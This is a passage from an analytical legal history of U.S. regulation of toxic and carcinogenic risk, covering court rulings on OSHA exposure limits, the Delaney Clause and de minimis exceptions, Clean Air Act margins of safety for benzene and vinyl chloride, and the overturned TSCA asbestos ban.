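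Industry groups called many of the limits unjustified, while unions said the package protected workers too little. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta, sided with both in 1992. Judge Fay's opinion in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA*, available on Justia, allowed OSHA to combine substances in one rule but required separate evidence for each limit. For most substances, OSHA had summarised a few studies and then asserted that the risk was significant. Its limit for bismuth telluride apparently relied on one animal study, which had found almost no effects at several times the permitted concentration.

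OSHA explained that it had often applied a safety factor, setting limits below the levels studied, because small studies can miss real effects. Fay found this too close to the reasoning the Supreme Court had rejected for benzene. He held that OSHA may make cautious assumptions only if they have some basis in reputable evidence, and that it had not explained how it chose the size of each safety factor. Other limits were too weak. OSHA admitted that its new limit for vinyl bromide would still leave 40 excess deaths per 1,000 workers. It blamed a lack of time and resources and did not claim that a stricter limit was infeasible.

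OSHA's cost analysis was also crude. To judge whether dry cleaners could afford a limit on their main solvent, the agency had compared their costs with the revenue of all personal services, including barbers and funeral homes.

The court set aside the entire rule but held off enforcing its decision while the government considered an appeal (OSHA 1993). According to NOAA's *Introduction to Occupational Health*, OSHA went back in March 1993 to enforcing the earlier "transitional" limits, many of which dated from 1971. Fay had a point about bismuth telluride, but setting aside the entire rule also removed limits that OSHA could probably have defended individually.

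### Why EPA won and OSHA lost

The wording of the two statutes differed less than the results suggest. A command that "no employee will suffer" is at least as protective as one to protect public health. But only the Clean Air Act required a margin of safety, and it had no counterpart to the definition Stevens relied on.

The evidence differed more. EPA had measurements of effects in children at the blood lead levels it wanted to prevent, and it calculated its limit step by step. Nobody disputed that benzene could cause leukaemia, which is far worse than a change in blood chemistry, but OSHA extrapolated from much higher exposures and declined to estimate the effects at low ones.

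The courts also differed. Wright was inclined to trust an agency's reading of its statute, while Stevens was alarmed by the power OSHA claimed. Marshall's dissent was one vote short of a majority.

Of these, the evidence matters most, especially whether the agency used it to estimate the danger. The lead cases are close to a controlled comparison. Wright heard the same trade association challenge lead rules under both statutes, and both agencies won, even though OSHA by then had to show a significant risk. Benzene regulation supports the same conclusion, since the limit struck down in 1980 stood after 1987 under the same statute, once OSHA had a risk estimate. The comparison is imperfect because the D.C. Circuit was friendlier to agencies than the Supreme Court and might have upheld the original benzene rule as well.

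A statute's wording matters most when an agency has no good estimate of the risk. In *Hercules*, the D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's tenfold safety factor under a statute that required "an ample margin of safety". When OSHA used similar factors under a statute without that phrase, the Eleventh Circuit treated their use as a failure of proof.

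## 1979 to 1996: whether agencies may ignore trivial risks under an absolute safety rule

In the Benzene case, OSHA wanted to regulate, and the Supreme Court required it to show that the risk was large enough to justify regulation. In the 1980s, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and EPA wanted to allow certain dyes and pesticides that caused cancer in animals, because they calculated that the danger to people was tiny. The law banned such substances outright, so both agencies relied on the de minimis exception, a court-made allowance for ignoring risks too small to matter, named after a Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

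### Plastic bottles and power stations

Judge Leventhal of the D.C. Circuit set out the exception in two cases in late 1979. One concerned unbreakable drinks bottles made from acrylonitrile, a chemical that had harmed laboratory animals. A little of it always stayed loose in the plastic. If the chemical passed into the drink, the plastic could count as a "food additive", which the FDA could approve only if it was proven safe. Monsanto's newest bottle contained about 3.3 parts per million of loose acrylonitrile, and tests that could detect 10 parts per billion found none in the liquid.

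FDA banned the bottles anyway. It projected from tests on bottles with more loose acrylonitrile, and it also seemed to rely on the principle that any two substances in contact will mix to some extent, which would make every container an additive to its contents. In the D.C. Circuit's *Monsanto Company v. Kennedy* (1979), Leventhal accepted the projection for the bottle FDA had examined but sent the case back for reconsideration. He held that FDA must find "with a fair degree of confidence" that more than an insignificant amount gets into food. FDA may also disregard an amount too small to raise any safety concern, even allowing for a wide margin of safety. It must explain any use of this exemption, but courts will rarely overturn a refusal to use it.

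During the case, chemists lowered the detection limit from 10 parts per billion to 0.1, and Monsanto stopped disputing that acrylonitrile leaked from its bottle. A ban on any detectable amount would have become a hundred times stricter in about two years without any change in the law.

The other case, the D.C. Circuit's *Alabama Power Co. v. Costle* (1979), was about EPA's permit rules for factories and power stations in areas with clean air. The Clean Air Act covered any change to a plant that increased its pollution, however slightly, but the court allowed EPA to exempt trivial increases. Leventhal wrote that unless Congress has been "extraordinarily rigid", an agency can probably make exemptions where regulation would bring "a gain of trivial or no value".

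That is nearly a presumption in favour of exemptions, but an exemption must serve the statute's purpose, and an agency can't justify one merely by showing that a rule costs more than it is worth. A rule that would save ten lives at enormous expense might fail a cost-benefit test, but saving ten lives is not a trivial benefit.

### Two dyes

FDA soon tried to apply the exception to substances that cause cancer. In 1985 Cooper, a former FDA chief counsel, wrote in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* that the agency had become more confident in quantitative risk assessment, which estimates how likely a given exposure is to harm people. In August 1986 FDA approved two dyes, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, for externally applied cosmetics, although it accepted that both caused cancer in laboratory animals.

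A panel of government scientists had estimated the lifetime cancer risk at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans at the time had faced those risks, the red dye would have caused about 27 cancers over their lifetimes and the orange dye almost certainly none. FDA proposed to ignore any lifetime risk below one in a million.

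The flat ban on cancer-causing colours, a Delaney Clause, dates from 1960. The FDA admitted that a literal reading would ban both dyes. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued.

Judge Williams, writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), accepted the risk estimates for the purposes of the case and agreed that the risks were trivial. Eating one peanut with the permitted level of aflatoxin, a natural poison, every 250 days carries a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer. The red dye carried a ninth of that risk. Williams thought the dyes would qualify for a de minimis exception if the statute allowed one, but he concluded "with some reluctance" that it did not.

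He relied first on the law's wording. For every danger except cancer, the law required FDA to weigh several factors, including how much of a dye people would probably encounter. For cancer, FDA could judge only whether the tests were appropriate and what they showed. Once it found that a dye caused cancer, the ban was automatic. The flexible rule for other dangers hurt FDA's case because it showed that Congress knew how to give the agency discretion.

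The drafting history supported the same conclusion. Some scientists had asked the House committee to let FDA permit minute amounts of a carcinogen if experts thought them probably harmless. The committee refused, quoting Arthur Flemming, the health secretary, who had testified that nobody knew how to set a safe dose and had promised to ask Congress for more discretion if scientists found out how.

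FDA argued that it was claiming only a negligible risk, not a safe dose. Williams thought this weakened its position, because if Congress had barred FDA from permitting doses that some experts considered harmless, it had surely barred doses with a small but real risk.

After the suit began, FDA also announced that the words "induce cancer" in the clause expressed a regulatory judgment, so a dye could cause tumours in rats without "inducing cancer" in the legal sense. The court rejected this as the same exception reworded. FDA could use the latest methods to decide whether a dye caused cancer in animals, but it could not conclude from a low human risk that the animals did not have cancer.

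Williams also thought that Congress could sensibly have chosen a rigid rule, because cancer frightened the public and legislators thought they were giving up very little. Congressman Delaney, after whom the clause is named, had said that colours had no value "except so-called eye appeal". The Supreme Court denied an industry petition for review in 1988.

The decision still let manufacturers sell a dye that contained a carcinogen, provided the dye itself was not carcinogenic. Another appeals court had already allowed FDA to approve Green No. 5, which contained traces of a carcinogenic impurity, because the dye as a whole had not caused cancer in animals. Williams distinguished that case because FDA had followed the literal words of the clause.

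### When a ban makes people less safe

FDA's best argument was that reading the law literally could defeat its purpose. Suppose a cosmetics company cannot use a dye with a one-in-20-million lifetime risk of cancer. It may switch to a dye that does not cause cancer but is poisonous in another way, with a risk of one in ten million. Customers would then face twice the risk, but the law would permit the second dye because it requires zero risk only for cancer.

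Williams gave this example himself and called the result "a clear loss for safety". As far as he could tell, nobody had mentioned the problem to Congress in 1960. He answered that legislators might fear deaths from cancer more than other deaths, and that FDA should ask Congress to change the law if it worked badly. He wrote that the moment to ask "may well have arrived", but that the court could not make an exception to the law itself.

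The example's figures were hypothetical, and the opinion named no real pair of dyes for which the ban would increase the danger. The argument was stronger for pesticides. Osteen pointed out in *Pesticide Regulation Issues* that rules based only on risk, such as the Delaney Clause, prevent regulators from comparing a pesticide with its alternatives, so they can increase risks to health or the environment while making food more expensive to grow.

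### Pesticides in processed food

EPA sets the limits on pesticide residues in food. The law allowed it to permit a carcinogenic pesticide on raw crops, and the residue could remain in processed food as long as its concentration did not exceed the raw-food limit. If processing raised the concentration above that limit, as drying grapes into raisins can, the residue became a food additive and the Delaney Clause for food additives applied.

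The ban therefore depended on concentration, which may have little to do with danger. Suppose, using invented figures, that pesticide A has a raw-food limit of 1 part per million, reaches 3 parts per million in raisins and carries a lifetime cancer risk of one in ten million. Pesticide B stays at 1 part per million and carries a risk of one in 100,000. The law would have banned A in raisins and allowed B, although B was a hundred times more dangerous. A National Academy of Sciences report called this problem the "Delaney paradox" in 1987. Its chapter *The Current System Theory and Practice* attributed the paradox to the interaction of two statutes, EPA's practices and growing knowledge about pesticides.

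In 1988 EPA announced that it would apply an exception for trivial (de minimis) risks. In May 1989, according to EPA's later account in the Federal Register, California, environmental and consumer groups, a union federation and several individuals asked it to withdraw its approvals for a number of carcinogenic pesticides. EPA withdrew some approvals but kept others where it considered the risk negligible. The dispute over four of those pesticides reached the federal appeals court for the western states.

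In the Ninth Circuit's *Les v. Reilly* (1992), Judge Schroeder ruled against EPA. She found the Delaney clause "clear and mandatory" and adopted the reasoning of the dye case. EPA argued that Congress had not been thinking about pesticides when it wrote the clause in 1958. But Delaney had proposed it largely because FDA had allowed small amounts of Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide, in food, and he wanted that door "slammed shut and locked".

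EPA also relied on the paradox. Schroeder replied that the agency was asking for "a more enlightened system than that which Congress established", and that any change was "for Congress to direct". Bills that would permit negligible risks were already pending.

The wording and the Aramite history support Schroeder's conclusion. But one of Williams's explanations for a rigid rule, that legislators might think lipstick colours worthless, did not apply to food, as he had recognised. Legislators could not have thought food worthless, and Schroeder did not discuss this difference.

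The ruling could also have affected raw crops. GAO, Congress's audit office, explained that EPA had a policy of cancelling a pesticide's raw-food limit if the pesticide needed a processed-food limit and could not get one. Grape growers might have lost a pesticide for fresh grapes because it could not get a limit for raisins. After the ruling, EPA proposed to revoke the processed-food limits in the case but was slower to act on the raw-food ones.

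### What Congress wrote in 1996

In the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, Congress took pesticide residues out of the definition of a food additive, which exempted them from the Delaney Clause, and applied one safety standard to raw and processed food. Under that standard, EPA may set a residue limit only if there is "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result" from a person's total exposure to the residue, including through other foods and drinking water. For carcinogens with no known safe dose, the House committee expected EPA to keep treating a lifetime risk of one in a million as negligible.

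The Act is also stricter than the old law in requiring EPA to apply an additional tenfold margin of safety for infants and children, because they may be more sensitive and studies of them are often incomplete. Regulators commonly divide the highest dose that had no effect on animals by 100, a factor of ten for differences between animals and people and another ten for differences among people. If that animal dose is 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the usual limit is 0.1 milligrams, and the children's margin reduces it to 0.01. EPA may use a different margin only if reliable data show that it will be safe for children. The stricter limit therefore stays in place when data are missing, which mattered in the later litigation over the insecticide chlorpyrifos.

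Congress also dealt with the substitution problem. EPA may keep an existing residue limit for some carcinogenic pesticides that fail the ordinary standard if the pesticide protects consumers from a greater health risk, or if losing it would significantly disrupt the food supply. Even then, the lifetime risk may be no more than twice what the standard normally allows, and the residue must be safe for children.

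The courts had advised going to Congress for a change in the law. Congress made that change for pesticides four years after *Les*, but it left the colour additive clause alone, perhaps because banning a dye threatens far fewer people's livelihoods than banning a pesticide.

### Red No. 3 and after

Public Citizen's 1987 case also involved Red No. 3, a dye used in food, medicines and cosmetics. The group wanted the court to end the dye's provisional approval. FDA was still studying whether the dye caused thyroid tumours in rats only indirectly, by disturbing their hormones, and the court declined to intervene. In 1990 FDA ended the dye's use in cosmetics because of the tumours, but left in place a separate, permanent approval for food and swallowed medicines.

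That approval lasted until January 2025, when FDA revoked it in response to a petition from consumer and health groups. In its Federal Register order, FDA agreed with the dye's defenders about most of the science. The dye had caused tumours in male rats but not in female rats, mice, gerbils or dogs, and the mechanism had little relevance to people. The highest human intake was 0.25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, while male rats showed no relevant effect at 35.8. FDA called this a 210-fold margin, although those two figures give about 143.

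The FDA concluded that Red No. 3 met the general test for colours, a "reasonable certainty of no harm", which is almost the same as the 1996 test for pesticides. It had to ban the dye anyway because two studies had found cancer in rats. Citing *Young* and *Les*, the agency said it had no discretion to consider alternatives. It also refused to convene an advisory committee because the finding required no scientific judgment. The ban takes effect on 15 January 2027 for food and on 18 January 2028 for swallowed medicines.

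A supposedly automatic ban had taken 35 years to reach food. The clause specified how FDA must treat a carcinogenic dye but set no deadline for reopening an old approval, and the agency acted only after outsiders petitioned.

On 9 November 2026, FDA used the clause again to revoke approval for methylene chloride, a solvent, in inks for marking fruit and vegetables, because it causes cancer in laboratory animals (FDA, 2026). The agency had relied on a risk assessment to approve the same chemical as a food additive in 1985. In 2026 it also withdrew approval for three solvents used to make certain food colours, but did so because industry had abandoned those uses. Zimmerman (2026), in *FDA revokes authorization of some chemicals used in food dye production*, reported consumer groups' concern that technicalities could still let carcinogens into food. In March, Senator Cory Booker had written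 to FDA urging it to grant a wider pending petition, which covered four solvents used in food production.

FDA also sought to widen its "threshold of regulation" exemption, which excuses some packaging chemicals from the food additive rules if only traces reach food, much as *Monsanto* allowed. In October 2026 it proposed to extend the exemption to chemicals that companies add directly to food, according to Main Street Independent's *FDA proposes allowing some chemicals into food without safety review* (2026). Farber (2026), in *FDA's Worrisome Proposal on Toxins in Food Additives*, considered parts of the proposal reasonable but warned that it could expand the use of toxic additives. *Monsanto* supports the extension less strongly than it supports the existing exemption. Leventhal was deciding when a leak is large enough to make a bottle part of the drink, whereas a company that adds a chemical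 directly plainly intends it to become part of the food.

### Writing a floor into a ban

Courts enforced the Delaney Clauses as written even when they thought the result unwise. If legislators want an agency to ignore trivial risks under an absolute ban, they need to write that exception into the statute. They can put it in the definition of what the law covers, as in *Monsanto*, or in the safety standard, as Congress did in 1996. A numerical threshold is harder for an agency to interpret broadly, but the statute must also specify how to calculate the risk, because an estimate such as one in nine million depends heavily on its assumptions.

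Legislators who want no exceptions should also say so. Under Leventhal's test, courts start by assuming that an agency may exempt trivial matters, and Williams had to study the 1960 debates at length to overcome that assumption.

Courts and government lawyers may read an exception to a ban as literally as the ban itself. Congress had allowed farmers to give carcinogenic drugs to livestock if an approved test found no residue in the meat. FDA wanted to count a residue as "no residue" if it posed no significant risk. In 1995 the Justice Department advised that FDA could not do so once a test had detected the drug. Congress had tied the limit to what a test could detect, so better tests would lower it even if the danger stayed the same.

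## 1981 to 1990: setting a margin of safety where no exposure is known to be safe

The Delaney Clauses banned carcinogens, while the Clean Air Act told EPA to limit dangerous pollution with a margin of safety. But many carcinogens are non-threshold pollutants, meaning that scientists know of no harmless dose. If "safe" means free of risk, the only safe exposure to such a pollutant is zero, and EPA can't set a limit below zero to add a margin. On that reading, EPA would have to forbid all emissions of the pollutant, even if whole industries had to close.

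### Ozone and a range of uncertain effects

EPA faced a mild version of this problem when it revised its ozone standard in 1979. It admitted that it could not identify a clear threshold for harm with certainty. The D.C. Circuit's *American Petroleum Institute v. Costle* (1981) describes how the agency chose a limit. EPA started from its estimate that harm to sensitive people most probably began between 0.15 and 0.25 ppm. It then considered less predictable dangers. Researchers had little evidence about especially sensitive people, ozone might do more damage when combined with other pollutants, and a few inconclusive studies suggested harm at very low levels. EPA set the limit at 0.12 ppm, a fifth below the bottom of the range.

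The American Petroleum Institute, an industry group, argued that nobody had proved harm below 0.25 ppm. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) argued that EPA's new limit of 0.12 ppm left sensitive people exposed to predictable risks, and a panel of EPA's consultants had recommended keeping the old limit of 0.08. Judge Robb upheld EPA's choice. He pointed to several studies that had found effects at 0.15 ppm or a little above, and he did not require each of them to be reliable. Under his ruling, EPA could "err" on the side of overprotection as long as it had evidence of a risk and was not guessing.

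Zero was never a realistic limit for ozone, since natural processes produce some of it, and EPA could treat the bottom of its range for ozone as a substitute for a threshold. For a carcinogen with no such range, EPA had no starting point for measuring a margin of safety. The Supreme Court returned to the problem for ozone and fine particles in Whitman in 2001, holding that a standard must be neither stricter nor weaker than public health requires.

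### Vinyl chloride and the argument for zero

Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, is a strong carcinogen, causing cancers that can take twenty years to appear. It fell under section 112 of the Clean Air Act, which covered pollutants that cause death or serious illness and required emission standards with "an ample margin of safety". In *Vinyl Chloride*, Marchant and Brownell (1989) blamed much of the trouble in carrying out section 112 on a basic dispute over which factors EPA could consider and how much risk was acceptable.

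In 1975 EPA saw two ways to read the section. One required zero emissions, which might close an industry to remove a risk of unknown size. EPA preferred the other, which let it require the best available control technology if the cost of closing the industry would far exceed the benefit of removing the remaining risk.

EPA's 1976 standard aimed to cut emissions by 95%. About 4.6 million people lived near the plants, and EPA estimated that a year of uncontrolled emissions would cause from less than one to twenty cancers among them. A 95% cut would reduce the upper figure to about one. EPA did not explain whether that was safe. The Environmental Defense Fund sued, then settled when EPA agreed to propose tighter limits and an eventual goal of zero. EPA made the proposal in 1977, took no final action for more than seven years, and withdrew it in 1985 because of the cost and the lack of better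 technology.

NRDC challenged the withdrawal. A panel of the D.C. Circuit accepted EPA's reliance on cost and feasibility, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1986), but the full court set that ruling aside and reheard the case. In July 1987 Judge Bork, writing for all eleven judges in *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), rejected both sides' positions.

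NRDC argued that section 112 dealt only with health, and that because EPA could not identify a harmless level of vinyl chloride, the limit had to be zero. Bork replied that Congress had left the choice of an ample margin to the Administrator's "judgment", and an automatic ban would remove that choice. Every pollutant EPA had listed or planned to list, except mercury, was a non-threshold carcinogen, so NRDC's reading would have made the margin of safety almost meaningless. Bork also relied on the Benzene decision for the idea that "safe" does not mean free of risk.

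The drafting history also supported Bork's reading. A 1970 Senate bill would have banned emissions of a hazardous pollutant unless the evidence showed that they were harmless. Congress replaced that rule with the margin of safety. EPA had estimated that zero limits for non-threshold pollutants would end coal and nuclear power, steelmaking, oil refining and the smelting of almost any metal. Bork did not believe Congress had ordered those shutdowns without any member mentioning them.

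NRDC's best evidence was a summary that Senator Muskie attached to a 1970 speech. It warned that plants "could" have to close and that some standards could allow no measurable emissions. Bork gave "could" its natural meaning and read the summary to mean that EPA may set a limit of zero but does not always have to.

Bork had more difficulty explaining why EPA could consider cost at all. In Lead Industries the same court had excluded cost under a law that required only an "adequate" margin, and section 112 used the stronger word "ample". Bork answered that air quality standards had to be based on criteria concerned only with health, whereas section 112 listed no criteria. But other parts of section 112 did mention feasibility, for example by allowing plants extra time to install controls. In Lead Industries, Wright had treated similar mentions elsewhere in the law as evidence that Congress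 had deliberately left cost out of the provision on air quality standards. Bork thought those in section 112 were too narrow to support that inference. His reading is plausible, but it relied partly on the deference that courts then gave to agencies' readings of unclear statutes.

### Why EPA still lost

EPA could consider cost, but it had done so too early. It had started with what technology could achieve and never decided whether the remaining risk was acceptable. At the hearing, the judges asked about a carcinogen known to cause harm at 100 ppm. EPA's lawyer replied that the agency could set the limit at 99 ppm if that was the lowest feasible level and the cost of a lower limit would grossly exceed its benefit. Bork found it hard to see how such a limit could be safe, since people would almost certainly suffer harm at 99 ppm.

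He therefore divided the decision into two steps. EPA must first decide what level of emissions is "safe", meaning that the risk is acceptable "in the world in which we live". It may consider only health at this step, and if it finds no level acceptable, it must set the limit at zero. EPA then decides how much stricter the limit should be to provide an ample margin of safety. Here it may consider cost and feasibility, but they cannot justify a limit looser than the safe level.

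The second step allows for errors in the first. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chemical gives cancer to 1 in 100 people who breathe it at 100 ppm. If risk falls in a straight line with exposure, it is 1 in 10,000 at 1 ppm and 1 in a million at 0.01 ppm. Nobody has observed those smaller risks. Bork noted that a straight line will show some risk at every level "because of the rules of arithmetic". The true risk at 0.01 ppm could be higher than the estimate, or zero. EPA could respond to that uncertainty by requiring the lowest feasible emissions, the policy it had wanted all along, but only after it had determined an acceptable level.

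Bork left it to EPA to decide how much risk was acceptable. The agency later complained that he had told it to ignore the benefits of an activity and the feasibility of controlling it, which people normally consider when judging whether a risk is acceptable. The criticism is fair, since Bork reused the Benzene decision's example of driving, a danger people accept partly because cars are useful. But if EPA could weigh benefits from the start, a valuable enough industry could justify almost any level of harm, as the answer about 99 ppm had shown.

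### The 1989 benzene rule

After the ruling, EPA asked the court to send back several of the agency's 1984 decisions on benzene, including a refusal to regulate some sources because the risk was too small. In 1988 it proposed four ways to define an acceptable risk: a case-by-case judgment, a limit of one cancer a year in the whole population, or a limit on individual risk of either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. Most commenters favoured the case-by-case method or the limit of 1 in a million.

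EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989) combined parts of all four. In the first step, EPA estimates the lifetime cancer risk of someone who breathes the highest predicted concentration near a plant, 24 hours a day for 70 years. It presumes that a risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 is acceptable, then checks that presumption against other health information, such as how many people are exposed, how many cancers it expects and how strong the evidence is. In the second step, it tries to bring as many people as possible to a risk of no more than about 1 in a million, taking cost and feasibility into account.

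EPA applied the method to four kinds of benzene sources. The last column gives the cost of the next stricter controls, which EPA decided not to require.

| Source | Highest individual risk | Expected cancers | Yearly cost of further controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vents at ethylbenzene and styrene plants | 2 in 100,000 (no new rule) | 1 in about 300 years | $0.2 million |
| Storage tanks | Cut from between 4 in 100,000 and 4 in 10,000 to 3 in 100,000 | Cut from 1 in 10–20 years to 1 in 25 years | $1.3 million |
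| Plants recovering by-products from coke-making | Cut from 7 in 1,000 to 2 in 10,000 | Cut from 2 a year to 1 in 20 years | $8.8 million |
| Leaking equipment | 6 in 10,000 (existing rule kept) | 1 in 5 years | $75 million |

The further controls for storage tanks would have prevented one cancer case every 100 years, at a cost of about $130 million per case. The same calculation gives about $100 million for the ethylbenzene and styrene plants and, using EPA's rounded figures, about $440 million for the coke plants. EPA could reject such expensive controls in the second step without claiming that they had no health benefit.

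At the first step, EPA let some sources exceed the figure of 1 in 10,000. The estimated risk from coke plants would still be twice that figure, and the risk from leaking equipment six times. EPA accepted both because it thought its emissions estimates were too high. For leaks, it had new information from companies but had not yet produced a better estimate, so it judged that the true risk was comparable to 1 in 10,000. It had said from the start that the figure was a benchmark and not a rigid line. Even so, EPA was using uncertainty to excuse a high estimate, whereas Congress had asked for an ample margin largely because estimates might be too low.

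The coke plants also show why EPA counted expected cancers as well as individual risk. About 100 people would face a risk between 1 and 2 in 10,000, but a group that small would have only one cancer every 5,000 years. Some 70 million people would face a risk below 1 in a million, among whom EPA expected one cancer every 25 years. Most of the remaining cancers would therefore occur among people whose individual risk already met the goal.

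EPA was still much stricter about benzene than OSHA. OSHA's 1987 limit left workers with an estimated risk a hundred times EPA's benchmark because OSHA thought a lower limit was not feasible. Under Bork's first step, EPA could not have relied on feasibility to justify its limit.

### What Congress kept in 1990

In 1990 Congress listed 189 toxic pollutants and required EPA to first set limits based on the controls that industry can achieve. Within about eight years, EPA must decide whether the remaining risk requires stricter limits. For that second decision, the U.S. Code preserves the "ample margin of safety" as it stood before the amendments, along with EPA's interpretation in the benzene notice, which Congress cited by date and Federal Register page.

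Congress added that EPA "shall" issue further standards if the person most exposed to a carcinogen still faces a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in a million or more. NRDC argued that the new standards had to bring the risk below that figure. In a case about chemical plants, the D.C. Circuit disagreed, because the law required an ample margin of safety for all these pollutants and made no separate rule for carcinogens (*Nat'l Res. Def. Council v. EPA*, 2008, FindLaw). EPA must therefore review its limits when the risk is 1 in a million or more, but it need not bring the risk below that figure. NRDC also objected that EPA had left its 1994 rules unchanged despite finding cancer risks near the plants of 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000, which is the most that EPA ordinarily presumes acceptable.

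Section 112 still provides for the two steps in 2026. The method depends less on judicial deference than it did in 1987, because Congress has since referred to it in the statute. But the President can exempt a plant from any section 112 standard for up to two years at a time, after finding that the necessary technology is unavailable and that an exemption serves national security. An exemption suspends a limit but doesn't change how EPA must set it. In 2025, President Trump exempted coal-fired power stations and chemical plants, among others.

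### Zero as a goal for drinking water

Three days after the vinyl chloride ruling, the D.C. Circuit upheld a target of zero under a different law, the Safe Drinking Water Act. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987) reports that the court allowed EPA to recommend zero levels in drinking water for five known or probable carcinogens. A target of zero caused less difficulty under this law because the Act separates the goal from the enforceable limit. The goal depends only on health and nobody has to meet it, while EPA considers cost and feasibility when it sets the limit.

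EPA still needs scientific support to set a goal of zero. Chloroform forms in drinking water as a by-product of disinfection, and EPA had set a zero goal for it because the agency assumed that any amount carried some risk of cancer. By 1998 the agency had concluded that exposure below some threshold carried no such risk, according to Water & Wastes Digest's *Court Overrules U.S. EPA's Standard Setting Procedure*, but it kept the goal. Industry groups sued, and in Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA (2000) the D.C. Circuit struck the goal down because the Act requires EPA to use the best available science.

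EPA could assume that a carcinogen had no safe level while the evidence was inconclusive, but it could not keep that assumption after accepting evidence against it. EPA's notice of May 2000 removed the goal of zero but left the rest of the rule on disinfectants and their by-products unchanged, so the immediate effect on water suppliers was small.

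## 1991 to 2026: the "unreasonable risk" wording, the asbestos ban and the 2016 repair

In the vinyl chloride case, the D.C. Circuit barred EPA from considering cost when deciding what is safe. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), by contrast, required EPA to weigh cost from the start. In 1991 a federal appeals court relied heavily on that duty when it set aside EPA's ban on asbestos. Congress rewrote the Act in 2016, but in 2026 the same court struck down EPA's ban on most uses of a solvent under the new wording.

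### The 1976 wording

Section 6 of the original Act applied if EPA found "a reasonable basis to conclude" that a chemical "presents or will present an unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. Some AI bills have since borrowed this phrase. EPA then had to choose from a list of remedies that ranged from bans to warning labels and record-keeping. The remedy had to "protect adequately against such risk using the least burdensome requirements".

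The opening words resemble endangerment wording, since a reasonable basis requires less than proof and "will present" covers future harm. The rest of the section made action harder. EPA had to consider a chemical's benefits, the availability of substitutes and a rule's economic consequences. Even after it found an unreasonable risk, it had to look for the least burdensome remedy that would be adequate. Courts then reviewed the rule for substantial evidence.

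### Ten years of work on asbestos

Manufacturers used asbestos, which resists fire, in insulation, cement, pipes and brakes. Its dust causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases. According to the Fifth Circuit's opinion in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), EPA began work on a rule in 1979. A panel reviewed more than 100 studies, and EPA concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. It expected the ban to save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. With discounting, that is about $3 million to $5.4 million per life.

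TSCA let challengers go to any regional appeals court, and this case reached the Fifth Circuit in New Orleans. That court had struck down OSHA's 1978 benzene limit before the Supreme Court did. Judge Jerry Smith, writing for a three-judge panel, agreed that asbestos was toxic and that EPA could use TSCA instead of leaving the problem to OSHA and other agencies. But he found fault with most of EPA's analysis.

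Two of Smith's objections were procedural. EPA had not let industry cross-examine all its main witnesses, which he thought wrong but not serious enough to overturn the rule. It had also estimated the benefits of some bans from "analogous exposure" data. He considered it a serious defect that EPA announced this only after the hearings closed, because nobody had been able to challenge the estimates.

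His main objection was that EPA had compared only two situations, one with no further regulation under TSCA and one with no asbestos manufacture. It had considered five versions of the ban, but they differed only in their dates. It had rejected labels and stricter workplace rules without calculating how many lives they would save, because it believed that no exposure was free of risk. Smith answered that Congress "did not enact TSCA as a zero-risk statute". EPA had to start with the least burdensome remedy, work out its costs and benefits, and then consider stricter ones one at a time. It could impose a ban only if nothing milder would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

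Suppose a product will kill 100 people. Labels would cut the deaths to 80 for $5 million, workplace controls to 12 for $50 million, and a ban to zero for $300 million. If EPA considers 15 remaining deaths acceptable, it must choose workplace controls. It can choose the ban only if it can defend a limit below 12. For asbestos, EPA had no estimate for the middle options, so a court could not tell whether the ban was necessary.

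Smith also criticised EPA for counting lives saved over only thirteen years and calling any later ones "unquantified benefits". EPA expected the ban on asbestos pipe to save about three lives for $128 million to $227 million, or $43 million to $76 million each, and argued that the uncounted lives justified the cost. Smith would not let EPA use them as a "trump card" when it had chosen the short period itself. He noted that a twenty-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than thirty years after the period ended.

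The short period made the ban look less beneficial than it was, but EPA's discounting method had the opposite effect. EPA discounted benefits as if they occurred at the time of exposure, although asbestos diseases usually appear decades later. At 3% a year, a life saved thirty years after exposure counts as about 0.41 of a life when discounted from the date of death, whereas EPA's method would have counted it as a whole life.

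The last objections concerned substitutes. EPA had banned some products that had no substitutes, expecting companies to invent them or apply for a waiver. Smith pointed out that applicants would have to prove their case and that EPA planned to grant waivers only in "very limited circumstances". Where substitutes existed, EPA had declined to assess their dangers, even when they were known carcinogens, because it did not want to delay action on a well-understood hazard. Smith replied that EPA therefore could not show that its ban would make workplaces safer.

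The court sent the rule back to EPA. The ban survived only for new uses and for products that had already left the market.

### How much of the defeat came from the wording

Environmentalists blamed the statute almost at once, according to an October 1991 news report cited by Nakayama (1992). In 2016, President Obama similarly complained that the old system was so burdensome that the country could not uphold even a ban on asbestos.

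They had a strong case, because Congress had written "least burdensome" into the Act, along with the duty to consider substitutes. Any court would have asked why EPA had not studied milder measures. The objection about substitutes also made sense as policy, since a ban could push companies towards something more dangerous. TSCA required EPA to consider that risk, which Judge Williams had worried about in the dye case but could not take into account under the Delaney Clause.

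But Smith required more of EPA than the Act did. He thought the Act listed its remedies in order of burden, and he took from that order the steps EPA had to follow. The list fits that description poorly, because restrictions on methods of commercial use came after labels and record-keeping, and an order to buy back products came last. The Act also did not expressly require a separate cost-benefit calculation for each remedy, and Smith himself cited a precedent that let EPA use its judgment without relying strictly on numbers.

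Smith also applied the substantial-evidence test more strictly than the D.C. Circuit had in 1978, when Judge Tamm used it to uphold a ban on PCBs based partly on "merely suggestive proof". Smith cited the Fifth Circuit's own benzene ruling, which required an agency to regulate "on the basis of knowledge rather than the unknown".

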